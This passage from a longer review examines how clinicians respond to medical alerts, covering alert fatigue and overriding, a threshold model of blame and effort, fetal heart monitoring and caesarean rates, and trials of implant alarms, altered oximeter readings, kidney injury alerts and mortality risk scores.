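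The military study provides some indirect support. The threat of lawsuits had a much larger effect on diagnostic testing than on inpatient care as a whole, which fits DeKay and Asch's argument that liability widens the range in which doctors prefer to test. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may often order a cheap test if one is available, but if there is none, she can act on her fear only by intervening. Tests can also lead to interventions, though. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 71% of practitioners would have given antibiotics to a man without urinary symptoms if his urine culture was positive, compared with 8% if it was negative.

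A lack of options can also lead people to ignore alerts. If the only possible response is drastic, a careful recipient will ignore some alerts that would have justified a phone call. An alert may also provide no way to take the step it is meant to prompt. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a hospital alert that was supposed to get nurses to request a specialist assessment for suicidal patients but gave them no way to make the request. It also relied on past diagnoses such as depression, whatever the reason for the current admission. A nurse who has to close such an alert and make the request elsewhere may well not bother.

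### Why people ignore alerts

Doctors neglected warnings long before hospitals had alert software. Parkerson and Eisenson (1980), in *Association of Patient and Physician Characteristics with Follow-Up of Abnormal Laboratory Results*, studied 19 doctors and their 166 patients with abnormal blood tests. The doctors followed up on the results for only 38.6% of the patients. They did so for 56.6% of white men and 31.7% of everyone else, and the difference remained after adjusting for factors such as age and type of medical problem.

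Software has greatly increased the number of warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. The review also describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four significant alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

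The usual explanation for ignored alerts is alert fatigue. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss true alerts too. The evidence that a high number of alerts causes this is fairly weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more alerts and reported a greater loss of vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports. Nurses on wards with many alerts may have been busier or received worse alerts.

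A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because she knows of a good reason to make an exception.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024 about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down these drugs. Prescribers overrode 37% of the alerts. The override rate was 4% in emergency care, 14% for hospital inpatients, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology.

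Much of this overriding looks more like judgement than fatigue. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with an earlier anti-inflammatory on record, but only about 4% of the rest. They also overrode 30% of the alerts for patients who break the drugs down poorly, compared with 39% for those who do so moderately well. Prescribers who dismissed alerts out of habit would be unlikely to make such distinctions. They may instead have believed that some patients had already taken the drug safely, though they could have been wrong about the danger. Prescribers also did not seem to grow wearier over time, since they overrode 40% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024.

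Workload affects how people respond to alerts, separately from the number of alerts. Another of the malfunctioning alerts prompted staff to check which medicines a patient took at home, and its override rate depended on the number of patients and how ill they were. During an emergency, a doctor may ignore an alert that they would examine on a quiet morning.

People may also distrust the monitor. Green and Chen cite interviews and observations in which judges resisted risk scores because they disliked the idea of software replacing or watching them, and experiments in which people disregarded accurate advice from algorithms. Distrust may also be selective. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

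Finally, acting on an alert usually takes effort. The recipient may have to read a patient's record, call a colleague, or persuade someone to give up a painkiller that works. This effort discourages her from acting even if she trusts the alert and has read it carefully.

### When to expect each error

Effort can be added to the model of blame described earlier, in which a recipient suffers a private penalty D if she ignores a true alert. Suppose that acting also costs her an effort K, whether or not the alert is true. If she otherwise gives full weight to the benefit B and the harm C, she will act when

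p > (C + K)/(C + B + D).

In the earlier example, B was 50 and C was 1, so the right threshold was about 2%. A penalty of 51 on its own lowers her threshold to about 1%, so she intervenes too often. An effort of 1 on its own raises it to about 4%, so she intervenes too rarely. If both apply, they cancel out and she acts exactly when she should. The effort can offset a penalty 51 times as large because she makes the effort every time she acts, but suffers the penalty only if she ignores an alert that turns out to be true.

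We should therefore expect overuse where people face severe blame for missed cases and can act with little effort, for example by ordering a scan with one click when someone else pays for it. Overestimating the probability of harm increases overuse. We should expect neglect where there are many alerts and each takes a lot of work to resolve, particularly if most are false. Recipients may then not read an alert closely enough to find out whether it matters.

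The painkiller alerts seem to fit this account. Choosing a different drug for a new patient in an emergency department is probably easy, while a rheumatologist may have to change a treatment that her patient has relied on for years. But this interpretation came after the results were known, and the two groups of patients differ in many other ways.

When blame is severe and the work is heavy, the model makes no clear prediction unless both are measured. Staff might then look for the easiest response that protects them from blame, such as recording a reason for overriding the alert without investigating it.

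Instructions can change how much effort it takes to act, as well as how much people are blamed for waiting. A prepared order form, for instance, encourages intervention by making it easier. This helps where people neglect alerts but does harm where they already intervene too often.

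## Fetal heart monitoring and caesarean births

The model in the previous section predicts overuse where people face severe blame for missed cases and can act with little effort. Childbirth fits the first condition well, since parents may sue if a baby suffers brain damage during labour. It fits the second less well because a caesarean is a major operation. Still, an obstetrician who is worried about a baby can order one at any time. Heart monitors that run throughout labour are prone to false alarms, and critics have long blamed them for unnecessary caesareans.

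### What the monitor shows and how staff respond

A cardiotocograph, or CTG, records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions as a continuous trace. Staff usually strap an ultrasound sensor and a pressure sensor to the mother's abdomen, though they can also clip an electrode to the baby's scalp. The older alternative is to listen to the baby's heart at intervals with a stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) reports that guidelines call for listening at least every 15 minutes in the first stage of labour and every 5 minutes in the second.

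Staff look at the baby's baseline heart rate (normally 110 to 160 beats per minute), how much the rate varies, and its temporary rises and falls. Some patterns, such as repeated slowing late in contractions, may mean the baby is short of oxygen. But the heart rate also changes when the baby sleeps and when the mother moves or takes opiates for pain.

Published rules classify traces as normal, needing closer attention, or needing immediate delivery. Even so, two people often read the same trace differently, and the same person may read it differently on another day.

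If a trace looks worrying, staff can turn down the drip of oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. They can also take a drop of blood from the baby's scalp and measure its acidity, which rises when the baby lacks oxygen. Or they can deliver the baby straight away, using forceps or a vacuum cup if the birth is far enough along and a caesarean if not.

Alfirevic and colleagues cite a false positive rate for cerebral palsy as high as 99.8%, even for traces with repeated late slowing or reduced variability. This presumably means that only about 1 in 500 babies with such traces has cerebral palsy, not that the monitor flags nearly every healthy baby. The figure is a somewhat unfair measure of the monitor, since most cerebral palsy has causes that precede labour, and staff use the trace to look for a shortage of oxygen. Even so, cerebral palsy is the outcome that parents and doctors fear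 most, and it rarely follows an abnormal trace.

### Continuous monitoring compared with listening

Alfirevic and colleagues combined 13 trials involving 37,715 women. Twelve of them compared continuous monitoring with intermittent listening. The table multiplies the rates in the listening groups by the resulting risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.63 means the outcome was 1.63 times as common with continuous monitoring.

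| Outcome | Per 1,000 with listening | Per 1,000 with continuous monitoring | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) | Low |
| Forceps or vacuum birth | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) | Low |
| Seizures in the newborn | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) | Moderate |
| Death around birth | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) | Low |
| Cerebral palsy | 2.6 | 4.5 | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) | Low |

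A rating of "low" means that further research is likely to change the estimate. The ratings are low partly because everyone in the trials knew which women had continuous monitoring. The apparent rise in cerebral palsy comes mostly from a small Seattle trial of very premature babies, and Alfirevic and colleagues think the rise may be due to chance.

Continuous monitoring therefore leads to about 23 additional caesareans per 1,000 women and prevents one or two seizures. Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that monitoring 667 women prevents one seizure and leads to 15 additional caesareans. If 15% of women would have a caesarean without continuous monitoring, which is closer to modern practice than the 3.6% in the trials, the number of additional caesareans rises to 61. The higher figure assumes that monitoring raises a high caesarean rate by the same proportion as a low one.

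The trials cannot show overuse, because it is unclear whether 15 caesareans are too many to prevent one seizure. Nobody knows how much lasting damage the preventable seizures do, and the trials did not assess the mothers' risks from the additional operations.

The figure of 15 also does not show how widely hospitals differed. The biggest trial to count caesareans took place in Dublin in the 1980s, with nearly 13,000 women in two groups of almost equal size. Twelve babies had seizures with continuous monitoring, compared with 27 with listening. There were only 14 more caesareans with monitoring (158 compared with 144), a difference small enough to be due to chance. There were also 121 more forceps or vacuum births, so each seizure prevented was accompanied by about one extra caesarean and eight extra forceps or vacuum births.

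The evidence for fewer seizures comes mostly from the Dublin trial, and the evidence for more caesareans mostly from smaller trials elsewhere. In the two trials that Alfirevic and colleagues rated as high quality, including Dublin, the risk ratio for caesareans was 1.27 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.83). The increase is probably real, but the headline figure of 63% makes its size look much more certain than it is.

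Dublin's obstetricians did very few caesareans in either group, each woman had a midwife to herself throughout labour, and the blood test was available. Any of these could explain why continuous monitoring hardly raised the caesarean rate there. The same kind of alert can evidently lead to very different numbers of operations.

### Whether a blood test limits caesareans

If verification steps like the blood test limit overuse, continuous monitoring should raise the caesarean rate less where staff can use the test.

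Alfirevic and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that being able to test the baby's blood makes a difference. The risk ratio for caesareans was 1.34 in trials where staff could do the test and 1.63 in trials where they could not, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (P = 0.17). Forceps and vacuum births rose more where the test was available, with a risk ratio of 1.27 compared with 1.05.

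The Dublin trial carries most of the weight among the trials with blood testing. Without it, their combined risk ratio for caesareans would be about 1.7, slightly higher than in the trials without the test. The difference between the two groups may therefore be due more to the particulars of the Dublin trial than to blood testing.

A Denver trial published in 1979 provides better evidence because it randomised high-risk women to three groups, much like the hypothetical trial in the first section.

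| Group in the Denver trial | Women | Caesareans | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent listening | 231 | 13 | 5.6% |
| Continuous monitoring with blood testing | 229 | 26 | 11.4% |
| Continuous monitoring alone | 230 | 41 | 17.8% |

Among women with continuous monitoring, access to the test cut caesareans by about a third. This removed about half of the increase caused by monitoring, so these women still had twice as many caesareans as the listening group. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of fetal scalp blood lactate measurement* gives a risk ratio of 0.64 for monitoring with the test compared with monitoring alone (interval 0.40 to 1.00), so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. The protocol also reports no differences in the babies' immediate health, but with fewer than 250 women per group, the trial could not have detected a rare harm from waiting for a test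 result.

Another possible check is fetal pulse oximetry, which measures the oxygen in the baby's blood through a sensor. According to *Association between intrapartum fetal pulse oximetry and adverse perinatal and long-term outcomes*, a review of trials found that adding it to a CTG reduced caesareans for worrying signs in the baby by about 35%, but the total number of caesareans hardly changed (risk ratio 0.99, interval 0.86 to 1.13). Perhaps many of the women who avoided an operation because of a reassuring reading later had one because their labour was too slow, or perhaps doctors who had already decided to operate recorded a different reason. In either case, a study that counted only caesareans for worrying signs would have made the check look much more useful than it was.

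These results give the verification step modest support. The Denver trial had a favourable result, but it was small and is more than 40 years old, and no other trial in the review randomised women to monitoring with or without the blood test.

### Software that flags abnormal traces

Staff may misread traces. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, tested whether software could help them avoid both missed emergencies and needless operations. The trial included 47,062 women in 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland, all of whom had continuous monitoring. For half of them, software also analysed the trace and displayed a blue, yellow or red alert, depending on how abnormal the trace was.

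The software did not recommend any action. Staff learned to use it, but the researchers gave them no extra training in responding to an abnormal heart rate. The trial therefore comes close to testing an alert without a prescribed response, although staff in both groups could see the trace and had the usual training in responding to it.

The alerts made almost no difference to the babies' health or the caesarean rate. In both groups, 0.7% of babies died or had one of the serious problems the researchers counted. The caesarean rate was 24.4% with the alerts and 23.8% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was large enough that an increase close to the 63% found in the older trials would have been obvious.

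Blood testing did increase, from 9.5% to 10.3% of women. This is only one of many outcomes the researchers measured, but the increase is what one would expect if staff who are unsure about an alert prefer a cheap test to an operation.

Many of the alerts were false. An expert reviewed 473 readable traces and judged the last red alert to be a valid reason for concern in only 58%. In 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. Staff could often have discovered this by checking her pulse, which may be one reason red alerts did not lead to more caesareans. Another is that staff without the software could presumably spot the worst traces themselves.

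Brocklehurst and colleagues had expected better recognition of abnormal traces to prevent harm and better recognition of normal ones to prevent needless interventions, but neither happened. Experts reviewed the care of 71 babies who had a poor outcome and signs of oxygen shortage, and judged that better care might have changed the outcome for 27 of them. Most of the preventable failures seemed to occur after staff had recognised the abnormality, when they chose the wrong response.

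This suggests staff needed help responding more than they needed another alert. But it does not suggest they were intervening too often. The experts reviewed babies who had come to harm, so they were likely to find cases in which staff did too little or acted too late. Experts reviewing healthy babies born by emergency caesarean might have found cases in which staff intervened unnecessarily.

### Lawsuits and the dispute over monitoring

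Continuous monitoring seems to lead to more operations for little visible benefit. Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse (2016) argue in *Electronic fetal monitoring, cerebral palsy, and caesarean section* that hospitals keep using it partly because of lawsuits. Nelson is a neurological researcher, Sartwelle a lawyer and Rouse an obstetrician.

Nelson and colleagues trace routine fetal heart monitoring to an old belief that a lack of oxygen during birth causes most cerebral palsy. Early advocates expected monitoring to eliminate nearly all cerebral palsy. Hospitals adopted the monitors before anyone had run a trial, because it seemed unethical to deny them to a control group. Later trials did not show that monitoring reduces cerebral palsy, but by then monitoring was standard practice. Nelson and colleagues argue that routine monitoring and related lawsuits now help keep caesarean rates above the level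 that is best for mothers and babies. When they wrote, about a third of American babies and a quarter of English babies were born by caesarean.

Lawsuits could lead to more caesareans in two ways. Hospitals might monitor more women, because the trace is a permanent record they can use to defend themselves. Doctors might also operate when a trace looks abnormal, because the same record would count against them if they waited.

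Some evidence supports the first of these. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a synthesis of 11 studies in which maternity staff saw the trace as "proof" of the baby's condition that would protect them from criticism and lawsuits, though they recognised that it gave them a false sense of security. These are reports of what staff believe, so they can't be used to estimate how many women would go without a monitor if nobody could sue.

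It is harder to show that fear of lawsuits turns abnormal traces into caesareans. If this fear were the main cause, one might expect the largest increases in American trials. Caesareans more than doubled with continuous monitoring in two trials in Denver, but they hardly changed in Seattle. The largest proportional increase was in Pakistan, where they nearly tripled. The trials differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but doctors seem to have had other reasons to operate, such as fear that the baby was in danger.

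The best argument for monitoring is that it appears to help some babies. The reduction in seizures is the best-supported result in the review, and it is larger, about 60%, in the two high-quality trials. *How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes?* (Barstow, Gauer and Jamieson, 2010) also describes a 1995 meta-analysis of nine of the trials, which found 59% fewer deaths from lack of oxygen, or about one death prevented per 1,000 births. If that is right, many people would accept the additional caesareans.

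But the interval for this result runs from 0.17 to 0.98, so it only just excludes no effect. Someone also had to judge which deaths were due to lack of oxygen, which may have been less reliable than counting all deaths. The count of all deaths shows no clear difference. Only one trial in the larger review, in Athens, found a clear reduction in deaths, with 2 in the monitored group and 9 in the other. Alfirevic and colleagues rated that trial's quality as low.

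Defenders of monitoring can also point out that the trials were too small to rule out an important benefit. According to Alfirevic and colleagues, a trial would need more than 50,000 women to test whether monitoring prevents one death per 1,000 births. An effect on cerebral palsy would be even harder to detect, because events during labour cause only a small share of cases. The lack of a clear difference in deaths is therefore weak evidence that monitoring saves no lives. But it isn't evidence of a benefit either, and those who want to monitor everyone arguably bear the burden of proof.

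Large observational studies suggest bigger benefits, but they are hard to trust because women who have continuous monitoring differ from those who do not. In *Intrapartum cardiotocograph monitoring and perinatal outcomes for women at risk*, Small, Sidebotham and colleagues (2019) reviewed 26 non-randomised studies and nine trials, and judged most of the non-randomised studies to be at critical risk of bias. The trials showed no significant difference in deaths even in mixed- and high-risk groups, though many guidelines recommend continuous monitoring for high-risk women in particular.

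Another problem is that all but one of the trials took place between the 1970s and the early 1990s, and equipment and training have changed since then. Alfirevic and colleagues accept this, but they note that newer technology for assessing babies in labour has mostly failed to show substantial benefits. INFANT, a modern trial, also failed to show one, but it compared two versions of continuous monitoring and so cannot show whether continuous monitoring is better than listening.

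### How well the case fits

An abnormal trace is an unspecific alert with partial guidance. Hospitals have rules for reading traces, and some call for immediate delivery. But Brocklehurst and colleagues note that British staff are expected to have training in how to respond to an abnormal trace, but that the training is not standard and most units do not assess individual competence. Staff also have to weigh the trace against other facts, such as how long labour has lasted and how fast it is progressing.

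The listening groups also had alerts, since a midwife could hear an abnormal heartbeat, and in most trials she could then quickly switch to continuous monitoring. No trial in the review compared continuous monitoring with no monitoring. The trials therefore measure the effect of replacing occasional listening with continuous monitoring, which has many more chances to produce an alert.

One trial of 4,044 women in Lund, Sweden, isolates this difference better because it used the same machine either continuously or intermittently. The risk ratio for caesareans with continuous use was 1.29 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.97), which is compatible with either a large increase or no increase.

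Continuous monitoring may also raise the caesarean rate for reasons unrelated to alerts. It makes it harder for women to move around or use a birthing pool, and it can draw staff's attention from the mother to the machine. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because women with continuous monitoring had more caesareans specifically for an abnormal heart rate or acidic blood in the baby.

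No trial in the review kept the monitor the same and varied the instructions. The Denver trial varied access to a test, not the instructions for when to use it and what to do with each result. Continuous monitoring probably leads to more caesareans, and it is reasonable to suspect that some of them do more harm than good, but the evidence cannot show that missing instructions are the cause.

Some hospitals give low-risk women a brief CTG when they arrive in labour. *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined five trials of this practice with 16,341 women. An earlier review had suggested that the admission CTG raises the caesarean rate by about 20%. With more than 3,000 additional women, the estimated increase fell to 9%, with an interval from a 14% reduction to a 37% increase. The admission CTG did not improve the health of mothers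 or babies.

Having a trace on arrival did lead to more monitoring, with 57.3% of these women going on to have continuous monitoring, compared with 46.7% of those whose midwives only listened. Staff who saw something ambiguous on the first trace may have chosen to keep watching, which seems cautious and inexpensive. But if the older trials' findings on continuous monitoring are correct, it also exposes more low-risk women to further false alarms.

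## Medical trials that switched an alert on or off

Most of the childbirth trials compared a machine with a midwife who listened at intervals, so they changed the monitor along with the alerts. A cleaner method is to run the same monitor on everybody and randomise who sees its signal. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with heart implants, oxygen meters, blood tests for kidney injury and software that predicts death. In some of these trials the signal led to many more interventions, while in others doctors did almost the same as before.

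### A heart implant with an alarm

In people with heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can collect in the lungs. Many have an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart if its rhythm becomes dangerous. Some of these implants also pass a small current through the chest to measure its electrical impedance. Fluid conducts electricity better than air, so a fall in impedance suggests that the lungs are filling up. The OptiVol system compares each day's measurement with a reference value for that patient and can sound an alarm when the gap passes a set level.

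*Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* (Assa, Vernooy and van Stipdonk, 2023) describes an early study of 34 patients in which the warning came about 13 days before hospital admission. That would give doctors time to adjust a patient's drugs and perhaps avoid the admission.

*Intrathoracic impedance monitoring, audible patient alerts, and outcome* (2011) reports the results of the DOT-HF trial, which tested this idea with 335 patients whose implants could measure fluid. The researchers randomly chose 168 patients to have a working alarm and let their doctors see the measurements. The other 167 had no alarm, and their doctors could not see the measurements. The manufacturer sponsored the trial, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research.

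| Over about 15 months | Alarm on (168 patients) | Alarm off (167 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits | 250 | 84 |
| Admissions for heart failure | 60 | 36 |
| Patients who died or had such an admission | 48 | 33 |
| Deaths | 19 | 15 |

The alarm led to about one additional visit per patient, and there was one additional admission for every seven additional visits. Patients with the alarm were admitted for heart failure at nearly twice the rate of the others (hazard ratio 1.79, 95% interval 1.08 to 2.95). The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be much smaller or larger.

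Admissions are hard to interpret here because they are both a costly intervention and the outcome the alarm was meant to prevent. More admissions could mean that more patients became seriously ill, or that doctors admitted patients they would otherwise have treated at home. The second explanation seems likelier, since an alarm should not affect how well a heart pumps. Assa and colleagues also report that admissions with no alarm beforehand were equally common in both groups, so the extra admissions were those that followed an alarm. At outpatient visits, doctors found signs of heart failure relatively more often in the patients without alarms, presumably because those patients came when they felt ill, while many of the others came because their alarm had sounded.

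This is probably overuse, but the trial does not prove it. The hazard ratio for death was 1.24, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.44, so the alarm could have prevented a third of deaths or more than doubled them. The researchers stopped the trial early because too few patients were joining, not because they had found harm. They later calculated that completing the trial would have been unlikely to show a benefit.

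DOT-HF tested an alert with a prescribed response, not an alert alone. According to Assa and colleagues, the alarm was supposed to bring the patient in to see a doctor, who reviewed the implant's data, examined the patient and then followed a standard treatment procedure. Admissions rose even though the visit let the doctor check the alarm before treating the patient.

One reason may be that the alarm was often wrong. In SENSE-HF, a study of 501 patients with the same system, neither patients nor doctors saw the signal for the first six months. The measurements passed the alarm level 253 times in that period, but only 12 of those signals predicted an admission for heart failure, a positive predictive value of 4.7%. The signal also missed 46 of the 58 admissions.

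The researchers then switched the alarm on. Doctors examined 210 patients within 30 days of their first alarm and found that heart failure had got worse in 80 of them (38%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.7%, because it counts any worsening with signs of fluid in the lungs, however mild, and not only admissions. Doctors may also have been more likely to find such signs because they knew an alarm had sounded. However, the 4.7% may understate the system's reliability, which was lowest soon after surgery. The system detected about 5% of admissions in the second month and 42% of those more than 148 days after surgery.

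A 38% chance that a patient is getting worse could easily justify a visit, but a 5% chance that he will need a hospital bed doesn't justify giving him one. Assa and colleagues argue that an examination a few days after a warning may be the wrong next step if the warning comes two weeks before any symptoms. If the patient seems well, the doctor can't tell whether the alarm is false or early, so it is hard to decide what to do after the visit. She also looks at the same measurements that set off the alarm, so her check is not fully independent of it.

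### Oxygen readings raised by three points

Bronchiolitis is a common infection of the small airways in babies. No treatment works well against it, so hospitals mostly help with feeding and give oxygen. Doctors measure the oxygen in the baby's blood with a pulse oximeter, a clip that displays a percentage. According to Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website for children's doctors, doctors have not agreed on the level at which a baby needs extra oxygen, but they generally choose one between 90% and 95%. They often use the same levels to decide whether to admit a baby, although the levels do not predict whether the illness will get worse.

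In *Effect of Oximetry on Hospitalization in Bronchiolitis* (2014), Schuh, Freedman and colleagues tested how much the displayed oxygen reading matters by altering it. The trial included 213 otherwise healthy babies with mild or moderate bronchiolitis at an emergency department in Toronto. The oximeter displayed the true reading for about half of them and a reading three percentage points too high for the rest, so a baby at 91% appeared to be at 94%. Neither the doctors nor the families knew which babies had altered readings.

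Doctors admitted 41% of the babies with true readings within 72 hours, compared with 25% of those with raised readings. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 37% of the first group had treatment lasting more than six hours, compared with 20% of the second. The three-point difference in the displayed reading therefore changed whether about one baby in six was admitted.

NEJM Journal Watch reports that the difference in admissions disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the displayed reading. One would expect this if doctors were responding to the number and not to something else about the babies. The three points also had little medical importance. Most oximeters are accurate only to within about two points either way, according to MDedge's *Clinicians "bedeviled" by oximetry readings*, and the researchers regarded the real difference in oxygen as minor.

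The inflated oxygen readings do not seem to have harmed the babies. No child in either group needed intensive care. The two groups had similar numbers of unplanned return visits and received extra oxygen about equally often. Of the 28 babies across the two groups whose oxygen was below 94% when they arrived, doctors sent 17 home at the first visit, and none of them was admitted to hospital in the next 72 hours.

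This is better evidence of overuse than DOT-HF provides, because the researchers looked in several ways for a benefit from the additional admissions and found none. The number of babies still limits this evidence, because a complication that affects one baby in 100 has more than a one in three chance of not appearing in a group of about 100.

The trial shows that the level at which doctors become worried makes a large difference to admissions. Nobody sounded an alarm or set a threshold for the doctors in Toronto, but many seem to have had one in mind and treated any reading below it as an alert. The trial does not show that doctors would admit fewer babies if they had no oximeter, because every doctor saw a reading. Without one, a doctor might admit a fast-breathing baby just to be safe.

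### Pop-ups about kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that hospitals measure routinely. An alert seems useful because the condition causes no symptoms and staff often miss it. About 15% of hospital patients have it, but it is recorded for fewer than half of them. However, it has many causes and no proven general treatment, which makes it poorly suited to an alert in that respect.

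*Automated, electronic alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Shashaty and colleagues, 2015) reported the first randomised trial of such alerts in adults, at the University of Pennsylvania. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports that 1,201 patients were in the alert group and 1,192 in the usual care group. After seven days, the groups did not differ on a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. Doctors requested about the same number of consultations with kidney specialists in each group.

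*Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (Medical Xpress, 2015), which reproduces a Yale University press release, describes more consultations and dialysis in one subset of patients, but no better care. An increase in one subset is weak evidence when there is none overall, because researchers who look at enough subsets will find one by chance. But Wilson thought that missing guidance might have been part of the problem. He said the team gave clinicians the tool "and didn't teach them how to use it".

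A later, larger trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software detected kidney injury in all of them but displayed an alert for only half. The alert popped up whenever someone who could order treatment for the patient opened the record. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the alert for that person for 48 hours, but the patient's other doctors still got it.

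The alert came with a little guidance in the form of a link to an order form for blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. The researchers deliberately left out anything that carried more than minimal risk, including intravenous fluids. They taught staff what kidney injury is and how the alert worked, but did not suggest treatments.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
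| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Dialysis within 14 days | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Death within 14 days, all six hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Death within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

Doctors who saw the alert ordered slightly more tests and more intravenous fluids, even though the form did not offer fluids. Fluids can help some patients with kidney injury and overload others. Specialist consultations did not increase, and the small difference in dialysis could easily be due to chance. In the alert group, 21.3% of patients died, had dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the group without it.

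The deaths in the two non-teaching hospitals are much more alarming. Of the 765 patients there, 59 died in the alert group and 33 in the group without alerts. The relative risk was 1.82 (interval 1.22 to 2.72), or 1.58 after adjusting for differences between the patients. Wilson and colleagues also checked these hospitals' records from two years before the trial and found that 8.6% of similar patients had died within 14 days, the same rate as in the group without alerts. This makes it less likely that the comparison group had unusually few deaths by chance.

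The researchers checked whether overtreatment explained the deaths. They had speculated that fluids were overloading patients, but accounting for fluids did not explain the deaths. If drips rose by the same four percentage points in these two hospitals as they did overall, about 14 additional patients got one, while there were about 26 more deaths than expected. Even if every additional drip had killed someone, that would explain only about half of the additional deaths. Drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths either.

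Wilson and colleagues also suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important work, or that doctors may have felt compelled to act for fear of legal trouble. There is little evidence for any of these explanations, and the result may be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they decided to divide them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. The alert group at the four teaching hospitals also had about 27 fewer deaths than expected, which almost exactly cancels the excess at the two non-teaching hospitals. Anyone who concludes that the alerts caused deaths at two hospitals should probably also consider that they prevented deaths at the other four, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would do both.

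Wilson and colleagues therefore treat the result as a hypothesis, but it is still a good reason not to assume that an alert is harmless because it only provides information. The ethics boards had let the researchers enrol patients without asking for consent because they judged that the alert posed minimal risk.

Other studies of kidney alerts also provide evidence that alerts increase intervention. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies, six of them randomised, with 41,837 patients in total. The table estimates the rates with alerts by multiplying the rates without alerts by the combined risk ratios.

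| Outcome | Per 1,000 without alerts | Per 1,000 with alerts | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney specialist consulted | 135 | 196 | 1.45 (1.04–2.02) | Very low |
| Dialysis | 59 | 68 | 1.16 (1.05–1.28) | Very low |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers after the injury | 71 | 53 | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) | Low |
| Death | 167 | 161 | 0.96 (0.89–1.03) | Low |

Putting nine more patients per 1,000 on dialysis is a substantial burden if they gain nothing from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors have no standard rule for when to start dialysis, and that alerts bring in specialists who may start it sooner. But some of these patients may have needed dialysis that they would otherwise not have received. The use of painkillers, which can damage injured kidneys, also fell, so the alerts led doctors to stop harmful treatment as well.

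Eight of the 13 studies combined the alert with advice or a fixed set of steps for patient care. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in dialysis between these studies and the five that used an alert alone. This counts slightly against the idea that missing instructions caused the increase, but it is far from decisive, because the comparison is between different hospitals with different alerts, and a real difference could easily go undetected in so few studies.

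### Risk scores that changed almost nothing

The health system that hosted the 2021 kidney trial also hosted REVEAL-HF, a trial in people hospitalized with heart failure, which is described in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022). Clinicians treating 1,590 patients saw an estimate of each patient's chance of dying within a year, as a percentage and as a category from very low to very high. Clinicians treating another 1,534 patients did not see it. MDedge reports that the estimate appeared while clinicians were entering orders, which is a sensible time to influence treatment.

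Showing clinicians the risk score had no detectable effect on treatment. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that patients in both groups of the trial had similar rates of heart failure prescriptions at discharge, implanted defibrillators, heart pumps, transplants and palliative care referrals. The main outcome, which combined death within a year and readmission within 30 days, occurred in 38.9% of patients whose clinicians saw the score and 39.3% of the others.

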